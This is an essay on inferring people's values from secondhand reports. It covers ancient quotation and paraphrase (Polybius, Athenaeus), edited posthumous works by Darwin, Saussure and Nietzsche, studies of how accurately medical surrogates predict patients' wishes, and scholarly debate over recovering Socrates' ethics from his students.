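In 1985 Wesley Thompson published "Fragments of the Preserved Historians—Especially Polybius", which Baron lists among the important contributions to the subject since Brunt. Thompson took historians whose work survives and asked what we would conclude about them from their fragments alone. Polybius is a good test case because his first five books are complete and long extracts remain from many of the others.

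However, those extracts are themselves a selection. According to Walbank, in *Polybius, Rome and the Hellenistic World*, Thompson argued that one of the main collections of extracts, taken from books 6 to 18, was a reworking of Polybius for a military handbook. If so, the surviving text makes Polybius look more interested in war than he was, and judging other reporters against it will give slightly skewed results. Walbank thought Thompson argued this "somewhat unconvincingly" but that the general question might still be open. He disagreed more firmly with Fergus Millar, who had argued that the surviving text, less than a third of the original, makes Polybius seem too Roman. Walbank replied that Rome's rise was Polybius' declared subject, and that Polybius began each year's events with Italy.

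Hau's comparison suggests that the greatest losses are of material that no later author wanted to quote. Throughout his history, Polybius interrupts the story to tell readers what he is doing, why he chose his material and what they should learn from it. Hau considers this running commentary unique among the substantially preserved ancient historians, yet none of it appears in the 651 later citations she collected. It would be among the best evidence of his values, because in it he says what he thinks history is for. Polybius also constantly attacks other writers, but only nine of the citations show this.

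The citations can also make a rare subject look prominent. Plutarch retells the story of a Gallic chieftain's wife who had a Roman centurion killed after he raped her, and says that Polybius had interviewed her. He also cites Polybius on the marriage of Scipio's daughter. Hau observes that a reader of these two passages might decide that Polybius was especially interested in women, marriage and sexual scandal, subjects that hardly appear in his surviving text.

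A shared bias does less harm when the reader compares two authors quoted by the same person. Athenaeus looked for much the same things in every historian, yet 10 of his 43 citations of Phylarchus contain pithy sayings in direct speech, compared with 2 of 36 for Polybius and 1 of 24 for Duris. He took religious customs from Duris four times and never from Polybius. Hau concludes that Phylarchus probably wrote more quotable dialogue, and that both he and Duris gave more room than Polybius to some colourful subjects. The comparison cannot show how much room they gave, because nobody knows what share of such passages Athenaeus picked.

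A reporter's sympathies can be hard to separate from those of the source, as Plutarch's biographies show. He closely follows Polybius' account of an invasion by Cleomenes, king of Sparta, but Polybius wrote that most people thought the move precipitous and daring, while Plutarch writes "precipitously and crazily". After describing the king's defeat, Polybius remarks that fortune decides the greatest affairs contrary to reason. Plutarch moves this thought to before the battle and adds that Cleomenes deserves special pity. Felix Jacoby, the editor of the Greek historians, assigned this passage to Phylarchus, partly because of its sympathy for Cleomenes. Hau replies that whatever doesn't come from Polybius need not come from Phylarchus, and she attributes the call for pity to Plutarch himself.

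### Whether Athenaeus added the moral

Athenaeus is an important test for a value learner because much of what he preserves concerns luxury and self-control. Gorman and Gorman (2007), in *The Tryphê of the Sybarites*, argue that he often added the disapproval of luxury himself. *Tryphê*, a Greek word for luxury, is strongly pejorative in Athenaeus.

Some of their evidence comes from comparing Athenaeus directly with Herodotus. Herodotus describes how Cleomenes, an earlier Spartan king of the same name, cut himself to death with a knife while under guard. Athenaeus cites Herodotus for the claim that he did it "out of drunkenness". Herodotus doesn't say this there, and elsewhere he rejects the Spartan story that strong wine had driven the king mad. In another passage, an adviser warns King Croesus against attacking the Persians because they are too poor to be worth robbing, and have neither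 figs nor anything else good. Athenaeus presents this as Herodotus' praise of figs. When Athenaeus quotes Herodotus on Smindyrides, he calls the man's soft living *tryphê*. Herodotus doesn't use the word there and gives no clear sign of disapproval.

Gorman and Gorman then use vocabulary to look for additions where the original is lost. In six quotations about luxury, drawn from at least three historians, Athenaeus says that people "ran aground" on it, like a ship. Gorman and Gorman found only six other metaphorical uses of the verb from before the Common Era, none of them clearly about a person's own vice. The moral sense became popular from the first century CE. Philo of Alexandria used it nine times, always about moral failings, and Clement of Alexandria used it ten times. Athenaeus is very unlikely to have found such a rare expression independently in several much older historians, so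 he or someone close to his time very likely added it.

The phrase usually occurs where Athenaeus introduces a story or moves between stories. Aristotle, for instance, apparently reported that the Sybarites had trained their horses to dance to the flute, which put them at a disadvantage in battle against the city of Croton. Athenaeus introduces the anecdote by saying that the Sybarites had reached such a degree of luxury that their horses danced even at feasts. Gorman and Gorman advise readers to keep the report about the horses but disregard the remark about luxury. They conclude that the tradition that luxury destroyed Sybaris is late and has little historical value.

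The vocabulary can't show that Timaeus didn't blame luxury for the fall of a city. He could have done so in other words, which Athenaeus then replaced with a fashionable phrase. Still, Athenaeus' wording alone is no longer good evidence that Timaeus blamed luxury.

In *Corrupting Luxury in Ancient Greek Literature*, Gorman and Gorman later argued that the idea of luxury as a destructive force in history came from early Latin prose, and that Greek authors of the Roman period projected it onto earlier events. In *Greek Luxuries*, a review of the book, Murray (2017) rejected its picture of Athenaeus as a creative manipulator. He sees Athenaeus as a compiler with a librarian's mentality, who gathered quotations about food and drink and gave exact references. Murray also points to earlier authors who had drawn the same moral about luxury, which Athenaeus could therefore hardly have invented. Diodorus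 tells much the same story as Athenaeus about Sardanapallus, the Assyrian king who lost his power through soft living, and Strabo supports what Athenaeus attributes to Ephorus about luxury at Miletus.

Murray adds that Sybaris was already a byword for luxury in Aristophanes, Plato and Aristotle. This shows that the city's reputation was old, but not that people already blamed luxury for its destruction. The two sides agree more about method than their tone suggests. Murray defends the quotations but treats the explanations Athenaeus puts around them as "a different matter", to be judged case by case.

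Olson (2018), in *Athenaeus' "Fragments" of Non-Fragmentary Prose Authors and their Implications*, extends Dominique Lenfant's work on Herodotus to Xenophon and Plato. He finds that Athenaeus' quotations are more or less reliable, that his paraphrases are not, and that the way Athenaeus cites an author generally shows which he is using. Hau found the same signals in the citations of Polybius. "He says" in the middle of direct speech usually marks a quotation, while "as Polybius reports" marks a paraphrase. But these signals can fail. Athenaeus claims to quote Polybius' verdict that Cavarus, a Celtic king, was a good man led astray by a flatterer. Hau thinks this is probably a paraphrase, because a separate extract describes the king's character at greater length.

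Even a fairly faithful paraphrase can change a person's apparent values. Polybius reports that young Romans had picked up Greek licentiousness, and that some would pay 300 drachmas for a jar of pickled fish. He then says that Cato the Elder, annoyed, told the people that the surest sign of the republic's decline was when pretty boys cost more than fields, and jars of fish more than ploughmen. In Athenaeus's paraphrase, Cato "was disgusted and cried out" that certain people had brought foreign luxury into Rome, paying 300 drachmas for a jar of fish and more for boys than for fields. Hau does not consider this a serious misrepresentation of Polybius. But Athenaeus attributes the historian's own remarks about the price and foreign habits to Cato. He also omits the ploughmen and the decline of the republic, so someone studying Cato through this version would miss his stated reason for objecting.

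### Darwin, Saussure and Nietzsche

Modern editors' working papers often survive, which makes their changes easier to trace and sometimes reveals the reason for them. Charles Darwin wrote most of his autobiography in 1876, for his family. His son Francis published it with cuts in 1887, five years after Darwin's death, and his granddaughter Nora Barlow restored the missing passages in 1958.

The 1887 version included Darwin's statement that disbelief had crept over him slowly until it was complete, but left out what came next. In the omitted passage, he said he could hardly see how anyone ought to wish Christianity to be true, because if it were, unbelievers, including his father, his brother and almost all his best friends, would suffer everlasting punishment. "And this is a damnable doctrine," he wrote. Darwin's widow, Emma, had asked for the passage to be left out because it seemed to her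 "raw", and because she thought few people still counted that doctrine as Christianity. She later asked Francis to omit a sentence comparing children's belief in God to a monkey's instinctive fear of snakes, partly because Darwin's view that morality had evolved was painful to her.

Readers in 1887 could therefore learn what Darwin believed about Christianity, but not that he objected to part of it on moral grounds. They might reasonably have concluded that he found the evidence unpersuasive but had no objection to the creed itself. Emma's notes also explain, in her own words, how she chose what to leave out, which readers of ancient texts almost never learn about an editor. Anyone reading other family papers edited by the same people would know to look for gaps around religion.

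Ferdinand de Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* was much further removed from its author. Saussure lectured on the subject in Geneva three times between 1907 and 1911, and died in 1913 without writing the book. Two colleagues, Charles Bally and Albert Sechehaye, who had not attended the lectures, compiled it from students' notes and published it in 1916. When Robert Godel traced the manuscript sources in 1957, he found no basis in the students' notes for the book's closing statement that the true object of linguistics is language "studied in and for itself". Rudolf Engler's critical edition later set the published text beside the notes, so readers could check the rest.

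The editors also changed the order of the material. In his last course, Saussure started with the variety of the world's languages and then moved to language as a system, but the book puts the system first and leaves geographical variety until near the end. Many later linguists took the book's closing sentence as a statement of what Saussure thought worth studying, and its position made it look like his conclusion. The lecture notes suggest that he cared much more about actual languages and their diversity than the book implies.

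The main change editors made in Friedrich Nietzsche's *The Will to Power* was to present his notes as a book. Nietzsche planned a book with that title but gave up the plan before his mental collapse in January 1889. His sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, and several collaborators then selected notes from his papers and arranged them according to one of his many outlines. The first edition, in 1901, had 483 sections, and the enlarged edition of 1906 had 1,067. The critical edition that Giorgio Colli and Mazzino Montinari began publishing in 1967 prints the notebooks in chronological order instead.

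Comparing Nietzsche's notebooks with the 1906 edition of *The Will to Power* shows how much the editors' arrangement contributed. In 1887 Nietzsche wrote a continuous, dated text on European nihilism, which the edition divided into four pieces, numbered 4, 5, 55 and 114. The edition ends with a note containing the line "This world is the will to power—and nothing besides!" Nietzsche wrote that note in 1885, about two years before he drew up the outline the editors used, yet it reads as the conclusion of the whole work. The notes are evidence of ideas he tried out. To find out which ones he endorsed, a reader has to compare the notes with the books he finished, where he could use those ideas or leave them out.

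### Relatives who predict a patient's wishes

People who report a living person's wishes can be tested more directly. When patients can't make medical decisions, doctors often ask a relative or other surrogate what the patient would have wanted. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how accurate surrogates are. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, patients in these studies said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and surrogates independently predicted their answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, and produced 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

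*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* summarises a review in which surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than legally assigned next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median agreement of 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent.

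Those figures overstate how well surrogates know individual patients if most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs of patients and surrogates with questions about an acute stroke. The surrogates predicted 76.5 per cent of the patients' answers correctly. The table compares the surrogates with someone who knew nothing about the individual patients and always guessed the more common answer.

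| Choice offered | Surrogates correct | Common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or a standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or an adaptive randomised trial | 49% | 58% |

The guesser would have beaten the surrogates every time. The study measures this with a statistic called kappa:

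κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the first choice, nearly everyone wanted the drug, so chance alone would produce about 95 per cent agreement. The surrogates' 96 per cent agreement therefore gives a kappa of only 0.18. For the last choice, kappa was −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

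The same correction applies to disciples. A disciple who attributed the common opinions of the time to a teacher would be right about many things, so a calibration that counted correct answers would make the disciple look perceptive. The informative cases are those where the teacher disagreed with most people.

Surrogates also seem to draw on their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. It suggests that differences in the risk each partner would accept may explain some of the surrogates' errors. If so, asking surrogates what they would want for themselves would help researchers estimate the bias. Few ancient disciples left a separate account of their own values that readers could use in this way.

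Talking beforehand helps less than one might expect, though the evidence is mixed. *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which couples' discussions made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know, and other work in which advance planning did not predict accuracy. Conversation may make people more confident without making them more accurate. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss values with a member of the research team did better than those who didn't. Hearing someone explain their reasons may be more useful than having discussed the subject before.

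Written records do not necessarily report a patient's wishes more accurately than relatives do. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study at several hospitals in which the care orders in patients' records matched the patients' expressed wishes only 30.2 per cent of the time.

All these studies test prediction, which is harder than remembering. A disciple who wrote down a lecture had heard the answer, whereas a surrogate may never have heard the patient mention ventilators. The patients' own answers are also an imperfect standard, because what a healthy person says they would want in a coma may differ from what they would want once ill, and researchers cannot ask a patient who is already unconscious.

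## What can be recovered of Socrates' ethics from his students?

Socrates, whom an Athenian jury condemned to death in 399 BCE, wrote no philosophy. He is better documented than Pyrrho because several people who knew him wrote about him. Whole works by three of them survive, but they describe very different men. Scholars use the term "Socratic problem" for the difficulty of separating Socrates from the characters who bear his name.

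### The witnesses

The earliest of the three, the comic playwright Aristophanes, is the only one who could have known Socrates in middle age. His *Clouds* was first staged in 423 BCE, when the other two were infants. In the play, Socrates runs a school where young men learn to dodge their debts and beat their parents. Comedy exaggerates, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates* follows Kenneth Dover's view that the character combines the traits of several intellectuals of the time. Aristophanes also seems to have disliked the new education. In Plato's *Apology*, a version of Socrates' defence speech, Socrates complains that most of the jurors grew up believing the play's portrayal of him.

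Xenophon, a soldier and historian, admired Socrates and wanted to clear his name. He lived about 15 kilometres from Athens, across a mountain range, and left on a military expedition in 401 BC, so he can't have spent many hours with Socrates. His Socrates gives advice on running an estate, a subject Xenophon knew and Socrates did not. In 1818 the German scholar Friedrich Schleiermacher objected that a man as conventional as Xenophon's Socrates would never have attracted a thinker like Plato. Later critics added that if Xenophon's defence were accurate, nobody could explain why Socrates was convicted. Dorion, in *The Rise and Fall of the Socratic Problem*, replies that Xenophon set out to show how Socrates helped his companions, which is a reasonable aim for a philosophy meant as a way of life. Xenophon's recollections, the *Memorabilia*, also impressed the first Stoics.

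The difference may have a more innocent explanation. Xenophon says that Socrates carefully found out what each companion knew, and Plato shows him adjusting his questions to the person in front of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a practical man like Xenophon might therefore have met a practical Socrates. If so, Xenophon could have reported what he heard honestly and still given readers an unrepresentative sample.

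Plato was about 25 when Socrates died and had probably known him for most of his life. Archaeology and other texts tend to confirm what he writes about Athenians' names, families and friendships. This shows that he knew the people in his dialogues, but not that they said what he wrote for them. He was also a philosopher with views of his own. The table compares the Socrates of Plato's early dialogues with Xenophon's, drawing on Dorion and on Wolfsdorf's *The Ethical Philosophy of the Historical Socrates* (2020).

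| | Plato's early dialogues | Xenophon |
|---|---|---|
| What good conduct depends on | Knowledge | Self-mastery first of all |
| Whether Socrates claims to know about ethics | He says he does not | He never admits ignorance |
| Refuting other people's beliefs | His usual method | He does it in one conversation in the *Memorabilia* |
| Courage | Arguments tend towards treating it as knowledge | Partly natural, but learning and practice can increase it |
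| Body and soul | The soul is the person's real self | Both need care |

Other students, including Antisthenes, Aeschines of Sphettus, Euclides and Phaedo, also wrote about Socrates, but only fragments of their work remain. These fragments can show whether Plato or Xenophon differed from the other students. They don't settle whether Socrates claimed ethical knowledge. Aeschines' Socrates says he had nothing to teach the young politician Alcibiades but hoped to improve him by loving him, but Antisthenes probably agreed with Xenophon that Socrates had practical knowledge and taught it.

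Aristotle looks more detached. He was born 15 years after Socrates died and came to Athens as a teenager in 367 BCE. The University of Vermont's *Aristotle's testimony about Socrates* notes that he could have talked to people who had known Socrates, but that he was also Plato's pupil and drew heavily on Plato's dialogues. Wolfsdorf largely discounts this evidence because most of what Aristotle attributes to Socrates appears in those dialogues, and Aristotle usually doesn't distinguish the historical Socrates from Plato's character.

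The main exception concerns Forms, the perfect and unchanging standards, such as justice itself, that Plato came to believe in. Aristotle says that Plato, not Socrates, held that Forms exist separately from the things around us. He can't have learned this from the dialogues, where the character Socrates argues for separate Forms. A. R. Lacey, quoted in Vridar's *Here's How Philosophers Know Socrates Existed* (2018), took this as a sign that Aristotle had other sources. Dorion accepts the point but calls it purely negative, since it tells us only that Socrates did not hold a particular theory.

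### A genre that allowed invention

Socrates' students could make things up as well as leave things out, unlike the reporters in the coin-flip and lecture examples, who only left things out. They wrote in a genre the Greeks called *Sōkratikoi logoi*, or Socratic discourses. Ford (2006), in *From “Socratic logoi” to “dialogues”*, places the genre's beginnings among the rhetorical writings of fourth-century Athens.

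Aristotle classed the Socratic dialogues as *mimesis*, or imitation. In 1911 A. E. Taylor argued that a proper imitation of Socrates would have to be faithful in its main points. Karl Joël had already argued in the 1890s that imitation in Aristotle's sense allows invention in the ideas as well as the setting. Dorion considers Joël's point the discovery that undermined the search for the historical Socrates.

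The works themselves support Joël. Plato, Xenophon and Aeschines all include anachronisms, which careful historians would have avoided, and several students wrote competing versions of Socrates' defence speech. Ancient readers also told a story in which Socrates hears Plato read his dialogue *Lysis* and exclaims at how many lies the young man is telling about him. The story is probably false, because Plato seems to have written the *Lysis* after Socrates' death, but the people who repeated it evidently found it believable that Plato made things up. In *Never-ending Crisis*, Linderborg (2023) cites another sceptic, the Epicurean philosopher Colotes, who dismissed the *Apology*'s story about an oracle as "sophistry".

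Scholars disagree about whether the ancients understood that writers conventionally invented conversations with Socrates. Flinterman cites Aldo Brancacci's view that they usually failed to distinguish the historical Socrates from the literary one. If Brancacci is right, some of the students' contemporaries may have taken invented conversations as fact.

According to Dorion, writers of Socratic dialogues could invent conversations freely but had to portray Socrates' character credibly. A dialogue is therefore better evidence of how Socrates behaved, and what sort of thing he cared about, than of the reasons he gave. Ancient lists of philosophers' tenets are also weak evidence of the philosophers' reasons.

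### Vlastos's argument

Gregory Vlastos, an influential historian of Greek philosophy in the United States, thought readers could still find the real Socrates in Plato. His 1991 book *Socrates, Ironist and Moral Philosopher* relies on five claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia and Rowe's *Just How Socratic Are Plato's "Socratic" Dialogues* (2002) together set out.

1. Plato held philosophical doctrines, and they changed over his career.
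2. Scholars can work out roughly when he wrote each dialogue, and match the order to the changes in his views.
3. In each dialogue, Plato gives Socrates whatever Plato himself believed at the time.
4. The early dialogues contain one philosophy and the middle dialogues another, and the two conflict on ten points.
5. Aristotle and Xenophon attribute the early philosophy to Socrates.

Vlastos concluded that Plato's early dialogues present the philosophy of the historical Socrates. These include the *Apology*, *Crito*, *Laches*, *Protagoras* and *Gorgias*. Their Socrates is interested only in ethics, says he has no knowledge, and believes that people do wrong only through ignorance. The Socrates of the middle dialogues believes in separate Forms and an immortal soul, and designs an ideal state. He also divides the soul into three parts, so that emotion can defeat reason. Vlastos thought the two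 philosophies were so different that no sane person could have held both at once.

He admitted that one person could have held both philosophies at different times. Plato might have invented the first when young and the second later. Nothing in the dialogues rules this out, so the evidence of Aristotle and Xenophon is essential to the argument.

Vlastos also had to explain how a man who claimed to know nothing could have had a philosophy. *Socrates, Vlastos, and Analytic Philosophy* (Wolfsdorf, 2019) describes Vlastos's influential account of the *elenchus*, Socrates' method of refutation. Someone states a belief, such as that courage is endurance. Socrates gets the person to accept some further premises, shows that they imply the opposite, and concludes that the original belief is false. But the contradiction shows only that the belief and the premises can't all be true, so the person could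 equally well keep the belief and give up one of the premises.

According to Vlastos, when the historical Socrates refuted a belief, he relied on both speakers being more confident of the premises than of that belief. In the *Gorgias*, Plato then supplied a better justification, in which Socrates assumes that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that contradict it. It follows that if Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent, they are all true. Most philosophers who study the early dialogues in Vlastos's style reject this account. The dispute affects what a reader can infer from a refutation. The premises are evidence of Socrates' values if he believed them, but he may have used them only because the other person accepted them, in which case they may reveal only that person's values.

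### Why most leading scholars reject it

Wolfsdorf reports that most leading scholars of Socrates now reject Vlastos's argument. Some of their objections concern the order of the dialogues. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, sorts Plato's works into three groups by date. Charles Kahn, the critic whose work Rowe examines, points out that three of Vlastos's middle dialogues fall into the same stylistic group as the early ones. Stylometry gives no clear order within that group, so it can't show that Plato wrote the supposedly Socratic works first. John Cooper wrote in 1997 that nobody objectively knows the order of the early and middle dialogues.

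Dorion thinks Vlastos undermines his own conclusion by how he treats the genre. Vlastos accepted that Plato put his own theories into Socrates' mouth in the middle dialogues. If Plato felt free to do that, readers need a reason to think he hadn't also done it in the earlier dialogues.

Vlastos thought outside witnesses provided that reason. He claimed that Xenophon fully supported three important points about the early Socrates and partly supported a fourth. Dorion finds support for only two of the four, both negative: Socrates had no theory of separate Forms and did not divide the soul into three parts. Xenophon's Socrates also discusses religion, education and art, so he isn't interested only in ethics, and he never professes ignorance about ethics. Dorion accuses Vlastos of citing Xenophon where he agrees with Plato and discrediting him where he doesn't.

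Using Aristotle to confirm Plato is circular if Aristotle learned about Socrates from Plato. Vlastos replied that more than a third of the 42 passages in a standard collection of Aristotle's remarks on Socrates do not come from the dialogues. But his one example, that Plato had studied with the philosopher Cratylus, is about Plato rather than Socrates. Kahn argues that Aristotle came too late to see past Plato's portrait of Socrates. Rowe is less dismissive. He thinks Aristotle relied largely on a general tradition about Socrates, and that a distinctive philosophy would have been easier to remember accurately, but he agrees that Aristotle was a poor reporter of other people's ideas.

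Kahn also denies that the dialogues contain two philosophies. He thinks Plato had his mature views in mind from early on and revealed them gradually, so a doctrine's absence from a dialogue doesn't show that Plato hadn't thought of it. Even the *Republic*, which divides the soul into three parts, says that every soul does everything for the sake of the good. Kahn takes this to be the same idea Socrates defends in the *Gorgias*.

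Rowe replies that the *Gorgias* and the *Republic* make different claims. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that people *want* only good things, while in the *Republic* he says that they *act* for the sake of the good, but that some of their desires are for other things. Kahn finds the claim in the *Gorgias* too implausible for Plato to have meant it literally, since people obviously want things that are bad for them. Rowe thinks it is a serious theory. Someone who desperately wants to succeed may always go about it the wrong way, and it would be reasonable to say that they don't really want any of the things they do.

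If Rowe is right, Plato at some point replaced one theory of motivation with another. Rowe considers it plausible that Socrates started the first, even if Plato developed most of it. His defence makes it more likely that the dialogues contain two philosophies, but attributing the first to Socrates still depends mostly on Aristotle.

Some of Vlastos's successors therefore make a weaker claim. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith, in a passage that Wolfsdorf (2020) quotes, say only that the early dialogues consistently portray a distinct philosophy as Socrates', and leave open whose philosophy it really was. This claim is easier to defend, but it is only about the values of a literary character.

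Kahn regards Plato's other dialogues as fiction but makes an exception for the *Apology*, because several hundred people heard the real speech and Plato would have risked embarrassment by straying too far from it. Dorion answers that the rival versions suggest authors felt free to rewrite even this event. Treating Plato's version as accurate also means preferring him to Xenophon without independent grounds. The philosophy in the *Apology* appears in other dialogues too, so anyone who accepts it as historical would have to accept parts of those dialogues as well.

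### What the students have in common

Wolfsdorf's standard is less demanding of the sources. He holds that it is reasonable to infer that a feature comes from Socrates if it is uniform across the Socratic literature, or at least a prevailing tendency, and nothing contradicts it. This literature includes what scholars know of the lost works, so the evidence comes from more authors than Plato and Xenophon.

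Of Socrates' ethical beliefs, the one his students' writings best support is that living well depends on some kind of knowledge. Antisthenes called practical wisdom the most secure wall. Euclides held that the good is one thing with many names, including wisdom and intelligence. In a fragment of Phaedo, Socrates says that reason cured the defects of his character. Plato's Socrates argues that knowledge is the only condition of the soul that is always good, and Xenophon's calls wisdom the greatest good. Wolfsdorf considers this strong evidence that Socrates thought knowledge necessary for well-being.

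Plato and Xenophon differ, however, on which virtues Socrates considered knowledge. Plato's dialogues tend to treat courage, moderation and justice as kinds of knowledge. Xenophon's Socrates identifies moderation and justice with wisdom, but not courage. Wolfsdorf concludes that Socrates probably thought some virtues were kinds of knowledge, and was perhaps undecided about the others.

Wolfsdorf's other main conclusions are just as general. Ethics, politics and reasoned argument were central to Socrates' philosophy. His experiences of something divine, which he called his *daimonion*, influenced his thought. He asked what things like justice are, and compared ethical knowledge to the skill of a craftsman. Wolfsdorf concedes that the broadest of these results are "disappointing", since most people would have guessed them before looking at the evidence. Dorion, despite his scepticism, reaches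 a similar view. He considers it almost certain that the themes common to Plato and Xenophon go back to Socrates, but says that the two writers' reasons and arguments often differ too much for anyone to reconstruct those of Socrates.

Wolfsdorf notices a circularity in using the rule to show that ethics was central. In some of Plato's dialogues, such as the *Cratylus* and *Theaetetus*, Socrates leads the discussion but ethics isn't the main subject. Excluding them on the grounds that Socratic literature must be about ethics would make the literature ethical by definition, which would reveal nothing about Socrates. Wolfsdorf suggests excluding them instead because Plato wrote them later, when his interests had moved beyond those of Socrates. This avoids the circularity but relies on the usual dating of the dialogues, which Vlastos's critics also question.

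Whether a tendency meets the requirement that nothing contradicts it depends on which witnesses count. Wolfsdorf concludes that Socrates' philosophy excluded the study of nature, but in *Clouds* Socrates and his pupils study insects and stars. Wolfsdorf can set the play aside as caricature, and he is describing only Socrates' mature thought. Plato has Socrates recall an early enthusiasm for natural science, so the play might have been based on an interest he had since given up.

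Tendencies the students share could also come from their common circumstances. A jury had convicted Socrates of impiety and corrupting the young, so anyone who wanted to defend him had a reason to show him being pious and improving young men, whatever else he had talked about. It is safer to attribute a shared tendency to Socrates when the students had no such reason, or when someone hostile to him reported the same thing.

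### Was happiness the ultimate end?

From at least the middle of the fourth century BCE, nearly all Greek ethical theories were eudaimonist. They treated *eudaimonia* (happiness or well-being) as the supreme value and the principle that governs the rest of ethics. Wolfsdorf presumes that Socrates considered well-being supremely valuable for human beings. It is harder to tell whether Socrates made *eudaimonia* the explicit basis of an ethical theory.

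Plato and Xenophon both present Socrates as discussing happiness. Xenophon uses "happiness" and related words 25 times in his Socratic works. In one conversation, the sophist Antiphon tells Socrates that philosophy should make people happier, but that Socrates lives in a way that would make a slave run away. He eats the cheapest food, wears the same poor cloak all year and has no shoes. Socrates replies that Antiphon confuses happiness with luxury. He says that needing nothing is divine, and that needing as little as possible comes closest to it.

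The students' frequent use of the word *eudaimonia* is surprising. In the surviving works of other philosophers from the fifth and early fourth centuries, words from its family occur only six times, four of them in Democritus. Nothing suggests that those philosophers built their ethics on *eudaimonia*. Something seems to have made the word important to the people around Socrates.

Wolfsdorf looks for the explanation in the word's history. It originally described someone whom a god, or *daimōn*, favoured. It then came to mean the well-being that such favour brings, and by the later fifth century it could mean well-being in general, which most people associated with wealth. Socrates was poor and believed that something divine guided him. The word would have suited a philosopher who wanted to say that a poor man in a god's service could be better off than a rich one.

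But the word *eudaimonia* would have suited his students equally well. Comedians had mocked Socrates' poverty, and his admirers wanted to defend it. They could have used the word to describe his life even if he never did. Wolfsdorf therefore calls it speculative to say that Socrates' ethics was explicitly eudaimonist. He had been more confident in 2017, before he examined how fifth-century writers used the word.

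He might have gone further by his own rule, since the two fullest sources agree and he cites nothing that contradicts them. He holds back because the students' defence of poverty would explain their agreement even if Socrates never used the term. His caution also separates two claims that a value learner could easily confuse: that Socrates cared more about living well than about anything else, and that Socrates had a theory in which every other value derives from it. The first could be true without the second, and the students' books are better evidence for the first.

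### Three tests from research on Jesus

Scholars of Jesus also study a man through his followers' writings, and they have developed explicit tests called criteria of authenticity. Holmén lists dissimilarity, multiple attestation and coherence as the standard ones, and scholars often add embarrassment. Godfrey (2011), in *Was Socrates man or myth*, tries such tests on the question of whether Socrates existed. The tests are also useful for more specific claims about what he valued.

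According to teaching slides from Santa Clara University, material in the gospels is "more likely to be historical" if it meets the criteria. Each criterion describes a kind of report that should be much more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false.

**Multiple attestation** is the principle that several independent witnesses are much more likely to report the same thing if it is true than if it is false. The usual difficulty is showing that the witnesses are independent. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates tells the jury that the oracle at Delphi led him to his philosophical mission, and Xenophon also tells the oracle story. But Dorion thinks Plato may have invented the story and Xenophon adapted it, in which case the two accounts count as one.

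Socrates' poverty is much better attested. In a fragment probably from a comedy of 423 BCE, a character asks where Socrates could get a decent cloak. The comedian Eupolis calls him a "babbling beggar". In Xenophon, Socrates estimates that everything he owns, including his house, would sell for five minae, less than a hundredth of his friend Critobulus' property. In Plato, he says he could afford a fine of one mina. The comedians can't have copied this from Plato or Xenophon, who were then children or not yet born. The comedians also mocked Socrates, while Plato and Xenophon admired him, so neither side had much reason to help the other's case, as with the opposed reporters discussed earlier.

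Socrates was poor, but people can be poor without despising wealth. One of the comic fragments gives some evidence of his attitude, adding that he never stooped to sponging a meal even though he was hungry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he also refused all his life to take money for what he did, so his poverty was probably not just bad luck.

The criterion of **embarrassment** applies to reports that were awkward for the person who made them. Reporters seldom invent stories that damage their own cause, so such a report is much more likely to exist if it is true. doc.surf's *Criterion of embarrassment*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of John the Baptist baptising Jesus, which makes John look superior to Jesus, and compares the principle to the way courts treat statements against a speaker's own interest. The main criticism is that it is hard to know what would have embarrassed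 someone long ago. A reader raises this objection on The Bart Ehrman Blog's *The criterion of dissimilarity in practice*, and the reply accepts it but says that historians always deal with probabilities.

The students both excused Socrates' poverty and admired it, so their remarks about it seem to pass this test but can be much weaker evidence than embarrassment alone would make them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a student ashamed of a poor teacher would mention his poverty 20 per cent of the time if it were true and 1 per cent if it were false. That student's report favours the claim by 20 to 1. If a student who thinks poverty proves a philosopher's virtue would mention it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 40 per cent if it were false, the same report favours the claim by only 2 to 1. Aeschines looks more like the second student, since he wrote that there is no poverty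 in being a fine and good person. The case for Socrates' poverty therefore rests more on the comedians than on the students' embarrassment.

It is harder to tell whether Socrates really claimed to be ignorant. In the *Apology*, recognising his own ignorance makes him wiser than other people, so Plato may have been proud of the claim. A reader therefore can't assume that Plato found it embarrassing and reported it only because it was true. Xenophon had more reason to be uncomfortable with such claims, because he wanted to show that Socrates' advice was useful. He would probably have left them out even if Socrates had made them, so his silence is only weak evidence against them.

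**Dissimilarity** applies to a view that differs from those common around the person and, in the strict version, from those of later followers. A reporter could not easily have picked up such a view elsewhere, so its presence in the report makes it more likely that the person held it. Wolfsdorf uses similar reasoning about the word *epistēmē* (knowledge). He finds no instance of it in any fifth-century philosopher outside Socrates' circle, yet Plato uses it almost 600 times and Xenophon 34 times. It also occurs at least twice in the few remaining fragments of Aeschines and in the title of a work by Antisthenes. Wolfsdorf concludes that Socrates probably used the word.

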